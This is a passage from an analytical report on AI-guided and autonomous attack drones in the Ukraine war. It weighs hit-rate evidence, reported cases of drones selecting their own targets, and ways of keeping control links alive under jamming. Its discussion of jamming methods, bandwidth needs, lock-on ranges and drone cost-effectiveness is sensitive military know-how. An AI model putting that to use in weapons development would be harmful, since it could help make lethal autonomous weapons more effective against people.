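| A new pilot (official) | As low as 10% | 10 | 7.5 times |
| Pilots on most missions (CSIS) | 10–15% | 7–10 | 5–7.5 times |
| Most units (official), or highly skilled pilots (CSIS) | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | 1.5–2.5 times |
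| A skilled, well-equipped pilot (Michael) | 80% | 1.25 | None |

The CSIS report's "eight or nine" drones per hit equal a hit rate of 11 to 12.5 per cent, so this looks like a restatement of the low baseline. Bondar also writes that guidance makes success three to four times more likely, which fits her figures only if unguided drones hit 20 per cent of the time.

Even the smaller gains would be worth paying for. If a drone costs $500 and hits 40 per cent of the time, each hit costs $1,250. Adding a $100 module that raises the rate to 75 per cent cuts the cost per hit to $800.

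A hit in these figures may not destroy the target. CSIS explains that the crews expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily where the armour is thin. If guided hits disabled a tank half the time, a guided drone that hits in 75 per cent of attacks would disable a tank in 37.5 per cent of them. If a skilled pilot's better-placed hits did so 80 per cent of the time, a pilot who hits in 40 per cent of attacks would disable a tank in 32 per cent. The guided drone would then hit nearly twice as often as the skilled pilot but disable only about a sixth more tanks.

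The early results also came from a small part of the fleet. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, 10,000 were AI-guided, though Bondar cautioned that the real number might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. From this, Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* projected "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if half the drones became three or four times as likely to hit and the total number of drones stayed the same, hits would only increase to 2 to 2.5 times the previous number.

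### Doubts from the front

Michael's unit tried machine guidance "a couple of times" and found the results "quite inconclusive". The software could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from the background, which happens less often in summer. He thought it would be most useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads. A couple of tests are too few to show that guidance doesn't work. His estimate of an 80 per cent hit rate for skilled pilots is far above the other estimates for manual flight, and probably reflects what a very good crew can do in good conditions.

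The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that neither army was using AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, which had been testing machine vision for almost two years, called the technology "raw". It said that guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but that crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. The software also had trouble following moving targets. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

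The same manufacturer said that FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target 500 metres away, whereas CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat. Different cameras, targets and weather could explain much of the disagreement. If a jammer near the target has a range of 300 metres, a drone that can lock on at 500 metres does so before reaching the jamming, but the pilot of one that can lock on only at 200 metres may lose the picture before choosing a target. Guidance could therefore help one crew a great deal and be nearly useless to another with a poorer camera.

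### Many more modules, few published results

Armies have bought much more machine guidance since then. Oleksii Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, had complained to Forbes that machine vision was developing more slowly than expected. But in September 2025, Litnarovych reported that Vyriy was starting mass production of a drone with TFL-1 as standard. By late 2025, around 20 brigades were using the module, according to Velhan. In April 2026, Smith reported in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* that another drone with TFL-1 had received the official classification that allows large-scale purchases.

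The largest delivery with a published number is of drones that use a different system, Skynode S. Rozouvan (2026), in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*, reports that the two companies began delivering 50,000 of them in July 2026, with German funding. The operator marks a target through the camera and the drone flies into it. The Fourth Law hasn't published a delivery total for TFL-1, though according to dev.ua it designed the module for production of hundreds of thousands a month.

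David Axe, the journalist who argued against remote-controlled robots after RAND's wargame, now thinks that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes how the guidance spread from FPV drones to larger fixed-wing ones, which began relentlessly attacking Russian supply convoys in spring 2026. The size of the orders suggests that he is at least partly right, because armies seldom keep buying a part that crews find useless. But more drones, longer range or better reconnaissance could also increase attacks on convoys, even without a higher hit rate.

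The Fourth Law says its TFL-1 module makes drone strikes two to four times as effective. No independent count for TFL-1 or Skynode S was available by early December 2026, though some users have reported results. Velhan, citing Le Monde, describes a unit whose first ten launches with TFL-1 all hit. At another unit, the Nemesis brigade, about half of the first 20 strikes succeeded.

The most detailed record from outside the manufacturers covers the HX-2, a 12-kilogram drone made by Helsing, the German company behind the Centaur AI pilot. Militarnyi, citing the German newspaper WELT, reports that a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry recorded five hits in 14 combat cases. Helsing replied that the drone hits almost every time in military trials. UNITED24 Media describes a reported 17 hits in 17 launches on a German range, and razomua.media reports that the drone struck 15 of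 17 targets in a 2026 exercise in Lithuania.

The last column of this table shows the range of underlying hit rates reasonably compatible with the results of so few attacks (a 95 per cent confidence interval).

| Drone or module | Setting | Hits | Plausible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 | One unit's first launches | 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| TFL-1 | Nemesis brigade | About 10 of 20 | 27–73% |
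| HX-2 | Combat in Ukraine | 5 of 14 | 13–65% |
| HX-2 | German test range | 17 of 17 | 80–100% |
| HX-2 | Exercise in Lithuania | 15 of 17 | 64–99% |

Chance alone poorly explains the difference between the HX-2's hit rates on the German range and at the Ukrainian front. If it hit equally often in both places, all nine misses would occur in the 14 combat cases only about once in 10,000 times. A hit rate from a test range therefore can't substitute for one from combat.

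The combat result doesn't isolate the effect of terminal guidance either. WELT's report mostly blames faults in the drone, including unstable video, limited target acquisition and awkward touch controls. Defence24 blames Russian jamming. The tested drones also lacked some of the planned AI tools, according to RBC-Ukraine.

Later reports from users describe better results, but the evidence is limited. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a sergeant says that Helsing's older HF-1 drone did poorly at first but now hits more than half of its targets near Pokrovsk. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* cites a Ukrainian state-media video in which soldiers put the HX-2's hit rate at about 80 per cent. Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment, and didn't answer a question about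 its current hit rate.

### Which attacks go into the count?

On the mission that DW's reporter watched, the HX-2's motor failed to start, the crew launched it on another try, and clouds then forced them to abandon the mission. On the next mission they hit a truck. The hit rate is 50 per cent if both missions count and 100 per cent if the abandoned one doesn't.

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept his own statistics while serving with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that 43 per cent of sorties hit the intended target and exploded. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he also counted requests that the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or interference.

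Counting manual drones from launch but guided drones only from lock-on would greatly overstate the benefit of guidance. Suppose 40 of every 100 guided drones fail before the pilot has found a target. If the other 60 lock on and 75 per cent of those hit, that is only 45 hits per 100 launches. The CSIS figures don't show whether the interviewees were counting guided drones from launch or from lock-on.

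Jamming can also prevent crews from seeing whether a drone hit its target. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, a company that had sold more than 15,000 guidance units by autumn 2024, told Reuters that crews couldn't always confirm strikes on heavily jammed targets. He was sure of three destroyed tanks and many strikes on supply targets. If a crew sees 50 hits and 20 misses in 100 attacks and can't tell what happened in the other 30, its true hit rate could be anywhere from 50 to 80 per cent.

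Crews don't assign guided drones at random, either. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2024 that the forces were using AI systems in special operations, and a brigade commander quoted in The Fourth Law's announcement says TFL-1 shows its advantages best in "special missions". Guided drones will look better than they are if the best crews get the guidance modules first, and worse if crews save them for heavily jammed targets that ordinary drones can't reach. Jajcay's ordinary drones had a different mix of targets again, since most of his team's sorties were against something another weapon had already hit.

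Cameras and jamming changed along with the software. Some guidance kits require a digital camera instead of an analogue one, and a better picture would help a pilot even without a lock-on. Jamming varies by month and by part of the front. Hit rates from 2024 and 2026 therefore reflect different battlefield conditions as well as different drones.

### Surviving jamming and replacing skill

Jajcay's records provide a rough check on whether the claimed improvement is plausible. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of his team's sorties, unexpected jamming by their own side about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones at least another 3 per cent. In total, about 37 sorties in 100 were lost to radio interference. Another ten or so hit the target without exploding, which guidance can't fix.

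Of the 63 sorties without radio trouble, 43 succeeded, or 68 per cent. If guidance saved the other 37 drones and they did equally well, the overall success rate would rise from 43 to 68 per cent. It would reach 80 per cent, the top of the CSIS range, only if all 37 hit and exploded, which is too generous an assumption. Some drones lose their link before the pilot has found a target, and terminal guidance can't save those, although cruise control may. If half of the 37 are lost that early, the rate rises only to about 56 per cent.

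Saving jammed drones could therefore make a team like Jajcay's about 1.3 to 1.9 times as successful. For larger gains, guidance must also make up for poor piloting. Jajcay says that pilots still need experience at the front after a basic course of about five weeks, and that even experienced pilots routinely miss and crash into trees and power lines. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

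The CSIS figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from replacing pilot skill and how much from surviving jamming. The hit rate rises from 10 to 15 per cent on most missions to 30 to 50 per cent with highly skilled pilots, roughly a threefold improvement. Machine guidance raises it to 70 or 80 per cent, which is a bit less than a doubling and close to the most that Jajcay's team could have gained by saving jammed drones. The two effects overlap, because skilled pilots are probably better at coping with jamming too. Still, the figures suggest that replacing skill may matter at least as much as surviving jamming, especially for an army that has to train thousands of new pilots.

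In both cases, hit rates improved while a person still decided what to attack. With the VGI-9, TFL-1 and Skynode S, a person picks the target. The HX-2's software can suggest one, but DW reports that the pilot has to confirm it, and that the drone can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed. DroneXL (2026) describes the same limit on a Ukrainian FPV drone that received TFL-1 in 2026. The higher hit rates therefore show an advantage of human-supervised weapons over remote-controlled ones.

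Software that chooses its own targets, which a few drones in the war reportedly use, might raise hit rates further. In the example where half of the radio losses come before lock-on, about 18 drones in 100 still fail because nobody has picked a target for them. If software found targets for all 18 and they hit as often as the other drones, it would add about 13 hits, as many as terminal guidance added in the same example. If it chose a valid target only 70 per cent of the time, it would add about nine hits on valid targets and four on wrong ones. But if only a tenth of the radio losses came before lock-on, even perfect target selection would add between two and three hits. No published count separates drones lost before the crew finds a target from those lost afterwards.

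## What has happened when drones chose their own targets in combat?

Only a few publicly known attacks reportedly involved a drone whose software picked the target by itself. Nobody has published a hit rate for these attacks to compare with the figures for piloted or guided drones.

The oldest disputed case is from Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that the weapons used there against retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack quadcopter. The panel described the drone as able to find and attack targets without a data link, but didn't establish that software had chosen a target in Libya or that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. STM, the manufacturer, says an operator has to choose the target.

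### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 Ukrainian manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist that his drones had killed people without human direction in a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that ten quadcopters flew to the front with no video or other connection, so nobody could approve or stop an attack. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the drones were programmed to fly 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which the software searched a set area for targets.

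People later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". This known result is more modest than Kokhanovskyy's claim that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

Nobody has said how many of the ten drones hit something. If a separate drone hit each of the two soldiers and the truck, three did. A single drone could have done all the damage if the soldiers were standing beside the truck, and more than three may have hit if several aimed at the truck. Even a confirmed three hits out of ten would be consistent with an underlying hit rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. New pilots hit about 10 per cent of the time and highly skilled ones 30 to 50 per cent, so the test can't show whether the software was better or worse than either.

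It is also uncertain whether the attack killed the soldiers. Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, and without a picture from just before the attack, it is hard to rule out that artillery or a piloted drone had already killed them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, because Ukraine officially has no weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

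Piloted drones were able to reach the area to inspect it after the test, so a pilot might have been able to attack the same soldiers and truck. But inspection drones can stay higher, where the radio link is usually better than it is for a drone diving at a target.

Kokhanovskyy says the project went no further because of existing restrictions. Ukraine reportedly bans AI from taking over the final stage of an attack on people. An academic told New Scientist that the test must instead have shown it was militarily better to keep humans in the loop. Kokhanovskyy's explanation seems more likely. Tom's Hardware reports that other officials at the same press event described talks between the government and defence companies about loosening the rules, which would be odd if the army had found such drones useless.

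Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has since said that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to Meduza, a Russian news site in exile. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Reports from 2023 also describe Ukrainian drones that found and attacked targets by themselves, but dev.ua says the army used them against vehicles, not infantry.

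Even with looser rules, commanders would have practical reasons for caution. A drone that attacks anything in an area may attack the army's own soldiers if they have moved into it, so each flight needs careful planning. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, one of the country's commanders said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions.

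### The V2U

Russia has used its V2U drone far more often. The small propeller-driven aircraft takes off from a catapult and carries a warhead of about 3 kg for 40 to 60 km. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the V2U's first known combat use to February 2025. By mid-May, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who had inspected recovered V2Us, thought Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day.

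The main evidence that nobody steers the newer V2U drones comes from wrecks. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other external link. The later drones had a camera and a small Nvidia computer, which reportedly runs a neural network that recognises vehicles, infrastructure and people.

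A drone with no receiver can't take orders, so no person could have approved or stopped an attack by one of the later V2Us. But the software may not have chosen the target, because a drone without a radio could also fly to fixed coordinates or look for one particular building in a stored picture. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* is also cautious, saying that the hardware could detect and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if developers have trained the software well.

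The best-known V2U attack happened in May 2025, before Russia removed the modems. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us detected a cluster of vehicles near a parcel depot in the village of Velykyi Burluk, and people at a nearby market, then formed a circle and dived. CSIS describes what appears to be the same attack and says the drones left a planned mission after detecting the vehicles and people.

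If that is right, the attack is a good example of what target selection could add, because nobody knew before launch that the drones would come across those vehicles, so nobody could have approved them as targets. But V2Us recovered a month or two later still had modems, and Long War Journal reports that an operator could fly the drone by hand over the mobile network. A person watching the video could have spotted the vehicles and redirected the group, and the attack might have looked much the same from the ground.

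The V2Us have colours painted on their wings, and CSIS suggests that the drones use their cameras to recognise one another by these colours. That would let six or seven fly together and scatter when air defences hit one, but CSIS says it can't confirm this. Even if CSIS is right, this wouldn't show that the drones choose their own targets, because drones can also keep formation on the way to a target that a person has chosen.

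In the Long War Journal article, John Hardie offers two explanations for why software might have picked a parcel depot and a market. The software may be unable to tell military targets from civilian ones reliably, or its developers may have programmed it to target civilian vehicles because Ukrainian soldiers often drive them. In the first case, the drones probably wasted expensive warheads as well as harming civilians. In the second, they worked as intended, and some of the vehicles may even have been military.

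CSIS says Russia has kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties. Those casualties may all have been injuries, because Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called a later attack, in July 2026, the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. An entry in an OECD database, *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), mentions V2U attacks on groups of people, including at markets. The entry is not good evidence of a further attack, because its summary was written by an AI from press reports and may describe Velykyi Burluk again.

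At Beskrestnov's rate of 30 to 50 a day, Russia would have launched 900 to 1,500 V2Us in a month, but there is a detailed public account of what happened to only seven. The Russian army could have learned much more, because about 350 attacks with each type of drone would usually be enough to tell a hit rate of 40 per cent from one of 30 per cent, and it would launch that many V2Us in one or two weeks. Without a video link, though, the army would need other drones to watch where the V2Us hit.

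### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Bondar was referring to an attack on 6 July 2026, in which a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap aircraft made of foam and plywood. Ordinary Molniyas home in on a target that an operator has locked onto, but this one reportedly had an experimental system for choosing its own target.

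The New York Times investigated the attack in August. According to The Insider's summary of the findings, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to a petrol station and left the software to choose a target there. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, says the drone crashed into a wall and the wreckage killed the three people.

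Meduza reports evidence that nobody was steering the drone. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, and drones of this type had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals. Ukrainian officials say the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so experts could see the terrain pictures it used to navigate and the code for the kinds of targets to attack.

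This is stronger evidence than the evidence for Velykyi Burluk, because it includes the target software as well as the lack of a radio. Reporters saw two other wrecks and photographed the computers inside, which Nvidia confirmed it had made. But the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so we have only the word of Ukrainian investigators that it was autonomous.

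*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (Hindustan Times, 2026) seem to overstate in their headlines how much the software decided. People chose the petrol station, and the software only had to find a tank in it. This was similar to approving a whole enemy formation as a target, which the Pentagon counts as a human choice. The Ukrainian quadcopters had much more freedom, since they could attack whatever they found in their area.

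Letting the software choose the target also gained the attackers little, because a petrol station doesn't move. A planner with a good photograph could have marked a tank before launch without losing any time. The drone's failure was unrelated to its choice of target, and a pilot with working video might have flown around the building. For the dispute about human supervision, the attack is therefore mostly evidence that the drone steered badly. Humans put civilians in danger by deciding to attack a petrol station in a city.

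Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, launching them in waves. Some exploded during the July attack and others failed to detonate, but there is no public count of how many hit a tank or another intended target.

### What the public gets to see

Reports from the autumn of 2026 add no clear new combat case. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), written in mid-November, cites only the Ukrainian test and the Zaporizhzhia strike as attacks that killed people. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that relied on a human-drawn map, apparently in a test. *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (The Insider, 2026) reports that a Russian group used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to try to develop a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones.

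There may have been many more such attacks. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone with no data link can leave investigators very little evidence such as video or an operator's log. If it destroys a truck 40 km behind the front, the defenders may assume that a person was flying it, and the side that launched it may not know it hit anything.

Observers can also mistake a piloted drone for an autonomous one. ZALA Aero, a Russian company, has improved the AI in its Lancet drones, which have been credited with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the final approach in footage of such a strike looked more like human steering.

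Manufacturers have products to sell, so they are more likely to publicize successes than failures. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that the company Swarmer has tested its drone-coordination software on more than 10,000 missions and that the software has proven effective. Without the number of hits, readers can't tell how effective it is. Researchers also say these missions do not yet involve a fully autonomous swarm.

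A single disclosed success can be misleading. Suppose 20 units each try ten autonomous drones, and each drone has a 10 per cent chance of hitting a valid target. There is a 77 per cent chance that the luckiest unit gets at least three hits. If only that unit discloses its results, the public will probably hear of a hit rate at least three times the true one.

Ukraine's autonomous drones could be doing worse than Kokhanovskyy's account implies, but the evidence about Russia's is probably skewed the other way. Ukrainian experts can learn most from drones that fell without exploding, because a successful attack destroys much of the hardware. Ukraine also has good reason to publicise a strike that killed civilians and to keep quiet about one that destroyed an air-defence battery. Russia's autonomous drones could therefore be hitting military targets more often than the public cases suggest.

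## Does jamming force weapons to decide for themselves?

The V2U drones that Russia flew in late 2025 had no radio, so nobody could have approved or stopped their attacks. CSIS attributes Russia's move towards such drones partly to electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to disrupt an enemy's communications and navigation. Advocates of autonomy expect other armies to follow for the same reason. They argue that in a serious war the enemy will cut the link between a weapon and its operator, making any weapon that needs permission to attack useless. They conclude that an army must let its weapons choose their own targets if it wants them to keep working.

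Enemies cut many radio links, but some radios are much harder to jam than others, and some drones don't use radio at all. A weapon that has lost its link is useless only if it still needs a human decision, and a crew can often make that decision earlier. If the target can't move, the weapon only has to navigate to it and doesn't have to choose anything.

### How a link fails

A jammer makes it hard for a receiver to pick out the signal it needs. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret compares a drone's link to a song on a loudspeaker. His unit can drown out the song with a louder one, or play a similar song over it so that the listener can't follow the words. The unit can also send false commands. For a while it sent Russian drones a command to disconnect from their operators and reconnect, and they disconnected,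 failed to reconnect and fell to the ground.

A drone's programming determines what it does when it loses its link. Some drones fly on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a good signal. Secret's unit can switch its jammer on and off to keep a returning drone circling until it runs out of fuel.

Terrain and distance can also break a link without jamming. A drone commander in Ukraine's Azov brigade who goes by Yas says in TWZ's May 2025 interview, *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War*, that state-supplied radio drones usually couldn't operate more than five to eight kilometres past the front. So many drones were flying that units had to agree on who would use which frequency.

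An enemy can also destroy the equipment on the ground. DroneXL (2026) reports that Russia used relay stations in Belarus to control attack drones over Ukraine, until Ukrainian intelligence located the stations by their radio emissions and Ukraine eliminated them.

### How much has to get through?

Steering a weapon remotely takes far more data than approving its target. In round figures, steering by live video takes about 2 million bits per second. A compressed photograph of the target takes 400,000 bits, and a coded yes or no takes perhaps 200, including proof that it comes from the real operator. If jamming cuts the link to 20,000 bits per second, a hundredth of what video needs, the operator can no longer steer, but the photograph still gets through in 20 seconds and the answer in a hundredth of a second.

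A slow signal is also harder to jam. A receiver needs a roughly fixed amount of signal energy for each bit, so a radio that sends a thousandth as many bits per second can in principle withstand about a thousand times as much jamming power. Signals in open air weaken with the square of the distance, so the same jammer would have to be at about one-thirtieth of the distance to have the same effect.

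A person's yes or no is worth little if they can't see the target. If a reconnaissance drone outside the jammed area can send them the picture, the attacking drone only has to receive the 200-bit answer.

### The radio tether at Fort Irwin

Remote driving proved demanding when the US Army tested prototype robotic combat vehicles at Fort Irwin, California, in 2024. Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions* reports that two robots needed five soldiers in a trailing vehicle, one to drive it and two to operate each robot. To keep the radio link, the soldiers had to stay within 1,000 to 2,000 metres of the robots in the open and within about 500 metres among trees or buildings.

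At that distance, tank guns and anti-tank missiles can hit the crew as well as the robots. Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman, who had led the Army's work on the vehicles, wanted the soldiers further back. The Army began to consider easier jobs for the first robots, such as laying smoke. RAND's wargame, which had two robots per control vehicle and required a direct line of sight, was therefore fairly realistic about remote control.

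The soldiers needed such a strong link mainly because the robots couldn't yet drive themselves well. An hour of video from one robot, at the rate above, is 7.2 billion bits. A self-driving robot that sent ten photographs in that hour and received ten decisions would need about 1,800 times less data. Norman said that robots and control vehicles could almost stop transmitting during parts of a mission. Breaking Defense expects the Army to need the link for firing even after the robots can drive themselves. It attributes this to US policy, although the Pentagon's directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

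A satellite link would let the crew stay much further away, but Major General Glenn Dean, who oversaw the Army's ground vehicle programmes, worried about delays above about 250 milliseconds. A robot moving at 20 miles per hour travels over two metres in that time, enough for its driver to overcorrect or for a shot to miss. The same delay hardly matters to someone who is only deciding whether the robot may attack.

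### Drones on a cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass thread as it flies. The thread carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam or to trace back to the crew. Faced with heavy jamming, both armies found it easier to improve the link than the drone's software. The Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 that they had run into trouble with machine vision and turned to fibre instead.

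According to the Atlantic Council, Russia's fibre-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable, and Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles there than Russia did. Ukrainian troops withdrew in March 2025. Other weapons contributed too, but Kursk shows that remotely piloted drones can help to win a battle under heavy jamming.

The share of drones on fibre has since risen quickly. In May 2025 it was less than 5 per cent in Yas's unit. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) puts it at no more than 15 per cent across the whole front in January. By April, fibre drones made up 32 per cent of Ukraine's daily strike-drone use and 24 per cent of Russia's, according to a Ukrainian general cited by UNITED24 Media. In September, Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reported that they made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard,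 up from about a fifth.

These figures cover different units and types of drone, so they don't form a single trend. The share of drones using fibre also varies widely along the front. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* cites an estimate of 60 per cent for Russian FPV drones in certain key sectors, and a Ukrainian drone operator in the Kharkiv region told Gwara Media (2026) that 90 per cent of the Russian attack drones in the combat area there used fibre.

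Yas estimated that a working fibre-optic drone reached its target about half the time, while the figure for radio drones could fall to 30 per cent. A fibre-optic drone with a 10 km range cost about $1,200, or about $2,400 for each one that reached its target. If a radio drone costs $500, the equivalent figure is about $1,670 at a 30 per cent success rate. Fibre would be cheaper per successful drone only if fewer than about 21 per cent of radio drones got through. But crews and launch sites are also scarce, and an important target may be worth the extra money.

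The fibre has other drawbacks. Ukrainska Pravda reports that the spool can weigh more than a kilogram, and that badly wound fibre causes failures in flight. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian drones, told CEPA that the extra load makes drones larger, slower and easier to shoot down. Most units fly them 15 to 25 km, though some now reach 50 km. Russia has also started putting fibre on larger aircraft. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reported in November that Russia was using more fixed-wing Molniyas with cables in several areas.

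Price and supply may limit the use of fibre more than physics does. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* reports that the price rose from $4–5 per kilometre to $20 or even $30 in early 2026, partly because AI data centres also use fibre. China makes over 60 per cent of the world's supply, and Russia's only fibre plant had not resumed work after Ukrainian drones hit it in spring 2025.

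Deliveries of fibre-optic drones to the Ukrainian military rose in 2026. It received 374,000 through state contracts in 2025, and by April 2026 it had received more than 92 per cent of that number again, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total* (2026). A Ukrainian soldier quoted by 404 Media (2026) said in May that the price of a 50 km spool of fibre had risen from $300 to $2,500 and that troops were using fibre less than before, which may have been true of his part of the front.

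### Relays and satellites

Russia has also found ways to connect operators to drones that fly beyond the reach of a cable. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* explains that its early Geran attack drones, a version of the Iranian Shahed, had no link to an operator and flew pre-programmed routes to fixed targets. In this case, Ukrainian jamming and air defences led Russia to increase human control. It added cameras and radios so that operators could redirect the drones in flight, along with better navigation antennas.

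The radios form a mesh network, in which each drone relays messages to others, so the data can take another route if one drone drops out. dev.ua's *Russia has increased the control range of drones to 175 km* cites research by KI Insights, a Kyiv think tank, which found that operators could control drones 150 to 175 km away, about twice as far as in 2025. A Molniya drone that can act as a relay costs $4,000 to $5,000, compared with about $1,000 for an ordinary one.

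Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes a September strike on a business centre in Kyiv. An operator steered the attacking drone by live video despite jammers throughout the city. A second drone circling almost 3 km above relayed the signal. Jammers near the target could still try to block the attacking drone's receiver, but the relay was probably so close that its signal was hard to drown out.

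Mesh networks need ground stations near the front and enough drones in the air. Each relay can also delay the video, which makes it harder to steer a drone into a fast-moving target. An operator would avoid much of this problem by approving a target and leaving the last stretch of flight to tracking software.

Satellite links offer longer range with less equipment. A Starlink terminal costs about 18,000 hryvnias ($420), less than the fibre for a 35 km flight. Ukraine has used these terminals on heavy bomber drones that fly a pre-programmed route until an operator takes over near the target. One such operator works from an office in Kyiv, according to the Nemesis brigade, quoted by Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

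Russia used smuggled terminals to even greater effect. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes Russian drones hitting moving trucks and other vehicles far behind the front in January 2026, in a campaign that reached up to 100 km. SpaceX blocked unauthorised terminals in Ukraine on 1 February.

Russia's response is the best available test of how an army reacts to suddenly losing its links. Ukrainian officers reported fewer FPV attacks near Zaporizhzhia and more glide bombs. One Ukrainian commander expected Russia to need about six months to find an alternative. That was a good forecast, since by mid-July a Russian unit was using a mesh network to pilot a Geran about 125 km from Russian-held territory. Russia also began testing Molniyas that chose their own targets, in May according to Ukraine,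 but most of the reported recovery came from new links. Russia still lost fighting power in the months in between, which a reliable autonomous weapon might have prevented.

Ukraine depends on the same company. IntelliNews' *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios* reports that Starlink outages have repeatedly disrupted Ukrainian drone units.

### Changing frequency, staying close and approving early

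Crews can also move to a frequency that the enemy isn't jamming. Yas described a race in which Russia learned to jam a channel and quickly spread the method among its forces, and his unit then moved to another. A new frequency may work only briefly, but a crew needs it for only one flight.

Another option is to bring the operator or a repeater closer. Azov crews have landed a repeater on a building's roof before flying an attack drone inside. But people who stay close are easier to kill. Ukraine's commander-in-chief reported hits on about 4,200 Russian drone-operator positions in February 2026 (Pohorilov, 2026, *Ukrainian drones hit over 105,000 Russian assets in February*) and about 10,000 in May (Odessa Journal, 2026, *Oleksandr Syrskyi*), though drones may have hit some positions more than once.

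If an operator approves the target before the link fails, the drone needs no new link. CSIS puts the average lock-on range in combat at 1 km, up from 300 metres, and it can reach 2 km in ideal conditions. A drone that locks on from 1 km and flies at 100 km/h may have to fly without supervision for 36 seconds.

| Method | Reported range | Reported cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Usually 15–25 km, up to 50 km | $700 for 35 km of fibre | Weight, breakage and supply |
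| Relay drones | 150–175 km | $4,000–5,000 per relay | Video delay, and several aircraft needed |
| Satellite | As far as the drone can fly | About $420 per terminal | The provider can switch it off |
| New frequencies | 5–8 km past the front for basic drones | No published figure | The enemy soon adapts |
| Nearby crew | 0.5–2 km at Fort Irwin | Five soldiers for two robots | The crew is within enemy range |
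| Early approval | Last 1–2 km of the flight | $50–100 per guidance module | Nobody can call off the attack |

Armies can combine these methods. For example, a relay could carry a photograph and an approval between a weapon and its operator until the weapon is close to its target, and tracking software could guide it the rest of the way.

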